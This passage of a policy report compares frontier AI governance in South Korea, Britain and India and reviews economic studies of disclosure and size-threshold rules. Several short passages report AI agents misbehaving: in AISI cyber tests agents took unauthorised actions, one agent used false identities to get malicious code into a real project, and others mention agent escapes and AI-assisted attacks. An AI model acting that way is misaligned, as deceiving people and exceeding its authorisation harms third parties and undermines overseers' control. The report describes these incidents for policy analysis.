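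The Act provides two partial safeguards. A committee chaired by the president oversees national AI policy, so the ministry does not make the final decisions on strategy. The AI Safety Institute evaluates risks and develops standards, which could give officials a technical opinion that is harder to ignore. Neither body is an independent regulator. The president is the frontier project's most prominent supporter, the minister is responsible for establishing or designating the institute, and the ministry keeps the power to issue orders and fines.

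Other checks come from outside the Act. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment's finances but not the model's safety. The National Assembly can question the minister, as it did in October. Bae said he had proposed the frontier project himself and that the minutes of some discussions were unfinished, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

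Later that month, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned that the project could give one group a monopoly and pressure companies to invest. Bae replied that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the two winners of the earlier contest, but had switched to an open call, and from grants to shares, to avoid favouring particular companies (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). An open call is fairer to other applicants, but the switch to shares worsens the ministry's conflict of interest.

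The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in 1974. South Korea could likewise move enforcement of the safety duties out of the ministry and leave the subsidies where they are.

Lawmakers have concentrated on other changes, introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could cover dangerous models that do not meet the Act's present test. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence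 and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

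## The United Kingdom and India: subsidised computing and the choice about binding rules

Like South Korea and the European Union, the United Kingdom and India subsidise computing, but they have left safety disclosure by frontier developers voluntary. The UK's governing party promised a frontier AI law in 2024, but ministers had not introduced one by early December 2026. India's government published guidelines in 2025 that advised against a separate AI law for the time being.

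### Britain's public machines

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of state-funded supercomputers for researchers and small companies. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened in July 2025 at a cost of £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. The University of Cambridge runs an older machine, Dawn, with about 1,000 Intel chips. In January 2026 the government committed £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times more powerful.

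At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, Isambard-AI would need about 531 days to perform 10^26 operations. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government aims to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops", a measure of low-precision operations per second. If all that capacity worked as one cluster, the same run would take less than a month.

The budget for the expansion is £1 billion, or £2.5 million for each of the 399 AI exaflops to be added. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaflop, so the government can meet the target only if the price of computing falls by more than three quarters or ministers add money. Ministers can also withdraw promised money, as the new Labour government did in August 2024 when it shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised the AIRR but never funded.

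UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, allots most of the computing time. A small project can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, worth about $30,000 at the late-November H100 price. Larger projects compete in separate calls, and the government has accepted advice to let programme directors steer large allocations towards national priorities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has priority access. Britain gives its safety testers publicly funded chips, which SB 53 did not do, but has not given them a legal right to access the models.

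### The frontier AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, it reported, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also settle how developers may use copyrighted works, delaying legislation by at least another year. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

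The government has since had a change of prime minister and has changed its language, but it has not committed to a bill. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the House of Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he was more dismissive at the Labour conference soon afterwards. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

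The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, not a ban. The point about infrastructure is true today, but the government is spending £1 billion to change that. Both arguments also concern models built in Britain, while most of the risk to British people comes from models built elsewhere.

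Narayan sounded firmer on 12 October. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The closest to a relevant law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider using the bill and related rules to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

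The bill would mostly regulate organisations that AI agents might attack. Yet Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament about the summer's escapes, concedes that every organisation affected had met its own country's cyber security standards. He also said that good security and monitoring around the agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Both points suggest that the duty should fall on whoever runs the agents.

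On 30 November, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that was probably AI-assisted, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international "guardrails". One is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also describes a new Cabinet committee on AI and another £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not mention a frontier AI bill. The next day, the political editor Shehab Khan objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

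### How the AI Security Institute gets access

AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts. Its non-binding agreements with leading developers let staff test models before release, sometimes with safeguards turned off to measure what a model could do for an attacker. Developers have reason to cooperate because they get expert testing from a body that may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they don't, and they can mention the test when they announce the model.

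Through this arrangement, AISI has measured how long a cyber task the leading models can handle reliably. From late 2024 onwards that length doubled every five months, and the newest models were improving even faster. In July 2026 its staff ran 122 cyber tests on agents with internet access and reduced safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent, powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5, created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI stopped the tests, investigated and published the results.

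However, companies decide when to cooperate. TIME reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave AISI access only afterwards. By July 2026 access had improved, and Narayan told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official explained that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would also not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September.

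The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Britain regained access within weeks through diplomacy, but companies had meanwhile launched three models that its testers had reportedly not seen, and ministers had no legal means of objecting.

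A British statute might have helped only partly. If it had required testing before a model's release in Britain, it could have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to some American organisations. For the other three, the companies would have faced a British legal duty and a contrary request from the US government, and could have resolved the conflict by launching later in Britain. British users would have had to wait somewhat longer, but the delay would have given officials something to bargain with.

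### The IndiaAI Mission's subsidy, step by step

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. According to a breakdown the government later gave Parliament, computing gets 45.6 billion rupees (44 per cent) and the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the programme gets 205 million rupees (0.2 per cent).

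The state does not own most of the chips. It uses discounted rental, in four steps:

1. The mission invites private data-centre companies to join a panel of suppliers. Applicants must show that they can provide suitable chips in India.
2. Qualified companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid becomes the price for that type, and other companies must match it to supply those chips through the scheme.
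3. Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and public bodies apply for computing time through an online portal. Officials review the project and decide how much time to approve.
4. The state pays up to 40 per cent of the bill, and the user pays the rest.

By August 2026 the mission had enlisted 15 suppliers and approved 237 projects for 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 chip-hours per project, roughly four times the limit for a small AIRR project. Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) puts the scheme's total at more than 38,000 chips and the subsidised price at about 65 rupees an hour.

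### What a start-up pays

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 30 billion weights on three trillion tokens of text. By the usual estimate of six operations for each weight and token, it needs:

6 × (3×10^10) × (3×10^12) = 5.4×10^23 FLOP.

An H100 does about 1.44×10^18 useful operations an hour at 40 per cent efficiency, so the run takes 375,000 chip-hours, or about a month on 512 chips. If 65 rupees is the price after a 40 per cent subsidy, the full tender price is about 108 rupees.

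| Price basis | Rupees per chip-hour | Cost of the run in rupees | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender price, after subsidy | 65 | 24.4 million | $271,000 |
| Tender price, no subsidy | 108 | 40.6 million | $451,000 |
| World H100 price, 28 November 2026 | 266 | 99.6 million | $1.1 million |

The subsidy saves the start-up 16.3 million rupees, and the low tender price saves it about 59 million compared with renting at the late-November world price. The 65-rupee figure is an average that includes cheaper chips, so a start-up that needs H100s may save less.

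The gap between the tender price and the world price is also a weakness of the scheme. A supplier that earns 108 rupees an hour from an Indian start-up could earn more than twice as much from a foreign customer, and the low official price does little for start-ups if they cannot get machines. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that suppliers were likely to look for customers abroad. Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to secure chips, memory and power.

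Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without government help, so subsidies mostly make it affordable a few years sooner, and that the state should spend more on data in India's many languages. He is right about the long-run trend, but H100 rents rose during 2026, and a start-up that needs to train a model this year cannot wait for prices to fall again. His point about data is stronger, since the mission's datasets programme gets less than 2 per cent of the budget.

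### Who received the chips and what they released

The mission gives separate, larger allocations to companies and universities that build general-purpose models. It had selected 20 proposals by August 2026, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models.

The best-known award gave Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of about 990 million rupees. In six months those chips could perform about 2.6×10^25 operations, which is above the EU's compute threshold but only a quarter of California's. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, and later released the weights of both. The larger model uses about 10 billion weights for each token and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so its main training run probably took around 7×10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of California's threshold.

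BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, released a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, and the start-up Gnani.ai released speech models. These are useful to people whom English-language systems serve badly, but they are not frontier models.

The Indian government may also become a part-owner of the AI startup Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is set to receive convertible instruments, which it can turn into equity, in return for subsidised computing. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million. The stake would also give the government a small version of the conflict of interest that South Korea's ministry has.

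### Why India chose voluntary measures

India's electronics and IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which means responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal.

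The committee reasoned that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many harms from AI. Fraud laws, for example, still apply when the fraud involves a deepfake. It recommended enforcing existing laws, amending them where they leave gaps, and encouraging companies to adopt voluntary safeguards. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, so that later rules could be based on harms that had occurred in India.

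This approach suits harms that have a victim and a culprit. It works less well for a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in its own laboratory, because nobody has yet broken a law and nobody outside the company knows. A voluntary database would also depend on companies to report their own failures.

India has since tightened some rules and left others voluntary. In February 2026 the ministry amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated content and to make platforms remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The same month, at a summit in New Delhi, leading AI companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises, which cover information about the models themselves rather than the content users see.

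Access to foreign models has also become less certain. Earlier in 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreigners, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee cited the recent American restrictions as evidence that foreign powers could cut off key technologies. This uncertainty strengthens the case for India's chip subsidy and for learning more about foreign models while they are available.

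### What each government can learn without a mandate

Officials in both countries can read what developers publish, whether voluntarily or under California's law, but they cannot count on seeing the confidential incident reports that companies send to regulators in Sacramento or Brussels.

Britain has a large advantage when developers cooperate, because AISI can find abilities and faults that a company's own testers missed. AISI learns much less about what happens inside a company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework.

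India knows most about the models it subsidises, because it can ask applicants for technical plans, check their progress and withhold computing from those that refuse. The government would not need a new law to require subsidised developers to publish safety tests, but it has no such leverage over OpenAI or Google, whose models far more Indians use. India set up its own AI safety institute in 2025, but the mission's five-year safety budget is about $2.3 million, enough for five or six investigations the size of METR's Hugging Face inquiry.

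### Whether to keep waiting

Governments that wait can avoid writing rules that soon become obsolete. A British statute drafted in 2024 around tests of chatbots might not have covered agents that escape during development. AISI can change its tests in a week, but Parliament would need months to amend a statutory list of tests. This is a good reason to leave technical details to regulators. A duty to report serious incidents, however, would not go out of date so quickly.

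Narayan argued in his October speech that expert institutions matter as much as legislation. Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. But the Factory Act that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter factories, and AISI's experts have no such right of entry.

Ministers in both countries also hope to attract investment. American technology companies pledged £31 billion to Britain in September 2025, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in India a month later. It is hard to tell whether a disclosure law would have deterred these companies. They already write safety documents for California and the EU, so a British or Indian law that accepted those documents would add little work.

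The shortage of domestic frontier developers weakens both the case for binding rules and one objection to them. India would gain little from regulating Sarvam as a frontier developer, but a law with California's threshold would not affect Sarvam, so fear of burdening Indian start-ups is a poor reason to reject such a law. Britain has a stronger connection to the industry because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. Neither country could easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but both could set conditions for selling a model to their citizens, as the EU does.

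The main argument against waiting is that a voluntary system is most likely to fail when officials need it most. A company has every reason to share good test results, but it has a reason to delay sharing an alarming one when a competitor is about to launch, and the government cannot compel it to disclose the result. The business committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants statutory powers to fill those gaps.

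Reliance on goodwill can also make the state and the companies harder to separate. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan behind the AIRR's expansion, intended to remain chair of a public research-funding agency after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes a broader case for legislation. It calls Britain's existing law "patchy and confused" and finds that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models. A small company that buys an AI service may therefore be liable for a fault it could not see or fix. Disclosure duties would help both these companies and regulators.

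AISI has cast doubt on relying on developers' safeguards. It advised Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and India, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Companies will be free to decline its terms unless members write them into their own laws.

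## What studies of earlier disclosure and threshold rules found

Governments that hesitate to regulate frontier AI often argue that disclosure duties slow innovation. Frontier AI laws are too recent to show whether this is true, but economists have measured how older rules affected research, patents and start-ups. The most relevant studies cover company accounts, patent applications, French labour law and European data protection. A disclosure rule can make individual firms innovate less, particularly small ones, but neither of the two main studies of rules that only require disclosure finds that innovation fell across a whole industry.

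### Publishing company accounts

EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish full accounts, including an income statement and a management report that discusses strategy and research. Countries may exempt smaller private firms, which then typically publish only a short balance sheet. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the EU let countries exempt firms with up to about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees, and some countries set lower limits.

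Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these differences to estimate how publication affects innovation. Some industries have larger firms, so a given limit requires more of them to report fully. The economists applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes in each industry, so that local booms and slumps could not distort the comparison. The share of chemical firms that had to report fully, for example, differed by roughly 10 percentage points between Germany and Belgium. The study covers up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018 and measures innovation with a confidential survey.

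When the rules covered another 10 per cent of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent of its average level. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16 per cent, but the industry's total did not fall.

Both results can be true. Suppose nine firms each spend €100,000 on innovation and a tenth spends €10 million. If the nine cut their spending by 20 per cent and the tenth raises its spending by 2 per cent, the nine together spend €180,000 less and the tenth spends €200,000 more. The industry's total spending rises by €20,000, even though most firms spend less.

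Published accounts hurt innovators mainly by showing competitors which markets are profitable, but they also benefit the firms that read them. Breuer and colleagues could partly separate the two effects. They estimated that the share of innovating firms fell by 2.3 percentage points, or by 1.8 points after adjusting for what firms learned from competitors, customers and suppliers.

A German reform provides a second test. Until 2007 only 5 to 10 per cent of Germany's limited-liability firms obeyed the publication rule, because nobody enforced it. After the government introduced a central register and escalating fines, more than 90 per cent complied. Innovation then fell most in places and industries where limited-liability firms were common. Total local spending on innovation also fell, largely in markets with only one or two firms, where firms had no neighbours to learn from. The financial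 crisis arrived at almost the same time, but firms reported fewer financing problems after the reform, so a shortage of credit probably does not explain the result.

The study cannot show how the largest firms respond to a new disclosure duty, which is a serious limit when applying it to AI. Europe's largest companies have to publish full accounts whatever the national threshold, so the comparison shows only the effects of extending the rule to smaller firms. Breuer and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2025, also could not tell whether small firms suffered because they were small or because they were the ones newly forced to publish.

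The American studies they cite found a similar pattern. One found that firms cut innovation spending and patenting after the government's EDGAR database put their financial statements online. Another found that the total number of patents in an industry rose.

### Publishing patent applications sooner

Patent applications reveal more useful technical detail than financial accounts do. Until 2000, American inventors could keep their applications secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate that this would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

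Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested that prediction with 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a counterpart for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which since the 1970s had published applications after 18 months. Because both applications covered the same invention, its quality could not explain why the US application attracted more attention relative to its counterpart after the reform, if it did.

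Later inventors cited the US patents 14.7 per cent more over ten years, and the citations came 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Very similar patents became rarer, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort on inventions a rival had already made.

The effect on research spending is less certain. Firms in slow-moving fields, where the reform brought publication forward the most, raised their research and development spending relative to other firms. An extra 16 months of acceleration was associated with a 4 per cent increase. Because this result compares different firms instead of twin patents, other differences between them could have contributed. Hegde and colleagues write only that publication "possibly increases R&D". Still, the fall in innovation that the laureates feared did not appear.

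Congress had also protected inventors. An applicant who gave up foreign patents could keep the application secret until the grant. An applicant whose invention was published before the grant could later claim royalties from anyone who had used it in the meantime. These protections make the reform a poor guide to rules that force companies to reveal secrets without compensation.

### French labour rules at 50 employees

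Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees took on many duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and negotiating a social plan before collective dismissals. These rules show how a sharp threshold can affect a growing company, although they don't concern disclosure.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied patenting by firms on both sides of that threshold. In their sample of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007, the share with a patent rose steadily with firm size, dropped just below 50 employees, and then rose again more slowly.

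The drop could have other causes, so the economists also examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Across 20,640 manufacturing exporters, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than others.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a new product would bring in €40,000 of profit a year and require two more workers, and the duties that begin at 50 employees cost €60,000 a year. A firm with 30 employees would develop the product because it would stay below the threshold, but a firm with 49 would not, because crossing it would leave the firm €20,000 a year worse off.

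Aghion and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules worked like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduced total innovation by 5.7 per cent. Most of that loss came from firms already above the threshold that expected to keep bearing the cost, so the dip below 50 employees accounts for only a small part of it. The total depends on the model's assumptions, but the dip and the weak response to demand come directly from the data.

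The harm was limited to incremental patents. A firm with a minor improvement had reason to drop it, while one with a potential breakthrough could expect to grow far beyond 50 employees and absorb the cost. The estimates leave out the benefits to workers, and the economists caution in a summary of their research that the regulations are not "all bad". An earlier study they cite found more innovation after Spain relaxed a labour rule tied to firm size.

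### European data-protection law

The costs of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a common example of European rules holding back technology, do not carry over directly to a transparency mandate. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, requires some disclosure but mainly restricts conduct. Companies need valid grounds, such as consent, to use personal data and must often delete it on request. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. An app that makes money by tracking its users may lose that income even if it meets every disclosure requirement. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework, by contrast, can usually go on training the same model with the same data.

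Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported the largest effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google removed many of those apps itself. The company had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, and the number available fell by more than 116,000 in one day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and thought the timing did not fit, but the Oxford researchers say Janßen's team missed this removal.

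The criticism seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of apps. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, although the Oxford researchers note that Google had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches. Neither side could fully separate the law's effects from those of Google's decisions without data that only Google has.

The evidence of harm is clearer for venture investment, at least in the short run. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises work by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman on deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 per cent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals.

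In 2025 the technology think tank ITIF used the same figure in *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent*, writing that venture investment had fallen by 26 per cent relative to the United States since the law. It also cited a $1.21 trillion gap between 2015 and 2024. If ITIF took the number from Jia, Jin and Wagman, it presented a fall in the number of deals over less than a year as a lasting fall in investment. The period for that gap also includes more than three years before the GDPR applied.

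Newer research supports a narrower version of the original finding. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This comparison helps to rule out a general decline in European technology as the explanation. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups. Jin and Wagman worked on both studies, so the newer one is not an independent replication. Its data also end in 2019.

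The GDPR also changed how established companies used computing. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (revised February 2026) that, after the law, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 per cent less data processing. Complying was equivalent to a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Data is likely to be a larger share of spending for a company that trains AI models, and a measure of production costs does not count products that companies never launched.

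### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. For instance, a factory that has to cut pollution may find a process that also wastes less material. Economists usually distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, in which regulation induces some innovation, from a strong version, in which it makes firms more competitive.

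In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) applies the hypothesis to AI, arguing that countries do not have to give up safety rules to innovate quickly. Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence. According to the article, an analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation".

In the footnote to that sentence, Abiri instead summarises Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb's analysis as finding that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean more innovation, since a firm can become more productive by closing its worst factory. Another footnote cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. That supports the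 weak version of the hypothesis, but only for the kind of technology the rules reward.

Abiri's other examples have similar problems:

- Tesla's success under California's zero-emission vehicle mandate is one company's history. The mandate also created demand for electric cars, whereas a reporting duty creates no buyers for AI.
- British financial start-ups raised 15 per cent more money after entering a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they test products under supervision. They volunteered for it and got help from the regulator.
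- The median time that the US drug regulator took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Those reforms made companies pay fees for reviews. The change shows the value of a well-funded regulator, but it does not show that reviewing drugs speeds up research.
- A survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity concerned digital assets, although Abiri introduces it as early evidence from AI regulation.

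Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, and reports that China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The more modest conclusion that the design of regulation matters more than its existence is reasonable, but the evidence does not show that transparency mandates would make AI developers more innovative.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, make a related argument from aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell more than a thousandfold as safety rules tightened. That drop is impressive evidence about safety but little evidence about the pace of invention. They also define innovation as responsible innovation, which assumes much of their conclusion.

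A transparency mandate might still prompt some of the innovation Porter described. Developers that have to publish test results have a reason to build better tests, and companies that sell testing would get more customers. An emissions limit is a stronger incentive, however, because a factory has to keep its pollution below the limit, not just report it.

### Firm size, fixed costs and what rivals learn

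In the European accounts study, small firms disclosed information and large firms benefited. American frontier AI laws mostly reverse this, because their heaviest duties fall on large developers and start-ups can read what those developers publish. Harm to small innovators is therefore a weak argument against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. It is a better argument against the EU's AI Act, which has no revenue test, although few small companies can afford to train a model above its systemic-risk threshold.

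The European accounts rule and frontier AI laws also differ in their fixed costs. The exempt European firms already prepared full accounts for their shareholders, so a duty to publish added little work, and the damage came from what competitors learned. Frontier laws require developers to prepare documents as well as publish them, and some require audits. Breuer and colleagues cite evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on financial controls and audits, hurt innovation at smaller firms through the cost of preparation and compliance. Sarbanes-Oxley is a closer parallel to Illinois's yearly outside audits than the European rule is.

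A large developer can absorb such costs more easily. The French rules resembled a 2.6 per cent tax on profit, which would be $2.6 million a year for a company with $100 million in profit and $260 million for one with $10 billion. The cost of writing a safety framework need not grow in proportion to profit, so it should discourage further growth much less. A charge that rises with a company's size would have an effect closer to that of the French rules, and New York's levy on large developers could be such a charge, depending on how the state divides it.

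Rules on conduct can be expensive to follow. In slides on the data study, Jiménez Hernández cites industry estimates that complying with the GDPR costs about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and more than €70 million for a large organisation. Those sums cover work such as securing data and handling deletion requests, which a pure disclosure rule would not require.

The most important difference between financial disclosure and AI transparency rules is probably how much rivals learn. Competitors can use a company's accounts to see which markets are profitable. They cannot learn this from a safety framework, and California lets developers remove trade secrets from the framework. The EU's public summary of training data could reveal more, because a developer's choice of data affects how good its model is.

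Leaving secrets out of the documents also limits the benefits of disclosure. Earlier patent publication helped later inventors because applications explain how an invention works. Other developers learn almost nothing from a vaguely worded framework. They would learn more from detailed accounts of a failed safeguard, but frontier developers, unlike patent applicants, could not later claim royalties if a rival copied their methods. Confidential sharing between developers could spread safety knowledge with less risk, but the public would learn less.

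### Could a $500 million threshold deter growth?

A revenue test creates the same kind of step as the French rule. A developer with a frontier model and $499 million in revenue avoids the heaviest duties in California and New York, which apply to one with $501 million. Firms do respond to disclosure thresholds. Breuer and colleagues cite research showing that some companies held down their size, at a cost to themselves, to avoid publishing accounts.

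How many developers would limit their revenue to avoid compliance depends on what compliance costs and how much profit they would give up. Suppose a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If compliance costs $5 million a year, the company needs $10 million of extra revenue to cover it. A company that could bring in $505 million in revenue would do better to stop at $500 million, but one that could bring in $600 million would give up $50 million in profit to save $5 million.

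| Yearly cost of compliance | Stopping at $500 million pays only if revenue would otherwise be below |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $502 million |
| $5 million | $510 million |
| $20 million | $540 million |
| $50 million | $600 million |

Few AI companies are likely to stay near a revenue threshold for long. A French manufacturer may add one or two workers a year and stay near the 50-worker threshold for a decade. An AI company whose revenue doubles from $400 million to $800 million passes the threshold with no reason to stop there, and turning customers away would alarm its investors.

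A company could more plausibly avoid the law through accounting. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company could delay a few large contracts from December to January and put off its duties for a year. That would weaken the law without reducing innovation. Splitting the company in two would not work, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

The revenue threshold is therefore unlikely to cause much of the damage seen in France, unless compliance becomes far more expensive. California's November proposals include mandatory standards and continuous inspection, which could raise compliance costs. Economists may never be able to measure the effect precisely. The French study covered tens of thousands of firms, but there are too few frontier developers to distinguish a dip below $500 million from chance.

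Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. A start-up in the EU could escape the presumption of systemic risk by cutting a planned run from 1.1×10^25 operations to 0.9×10^25, which would also save about $3.5 million in computing at $2.50 per H100-hour. Its model would probably be only slightly weaker, though the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk. A start-up would gain much less by staying below California's threshold, since a developer with little revenue has only light duties above it.

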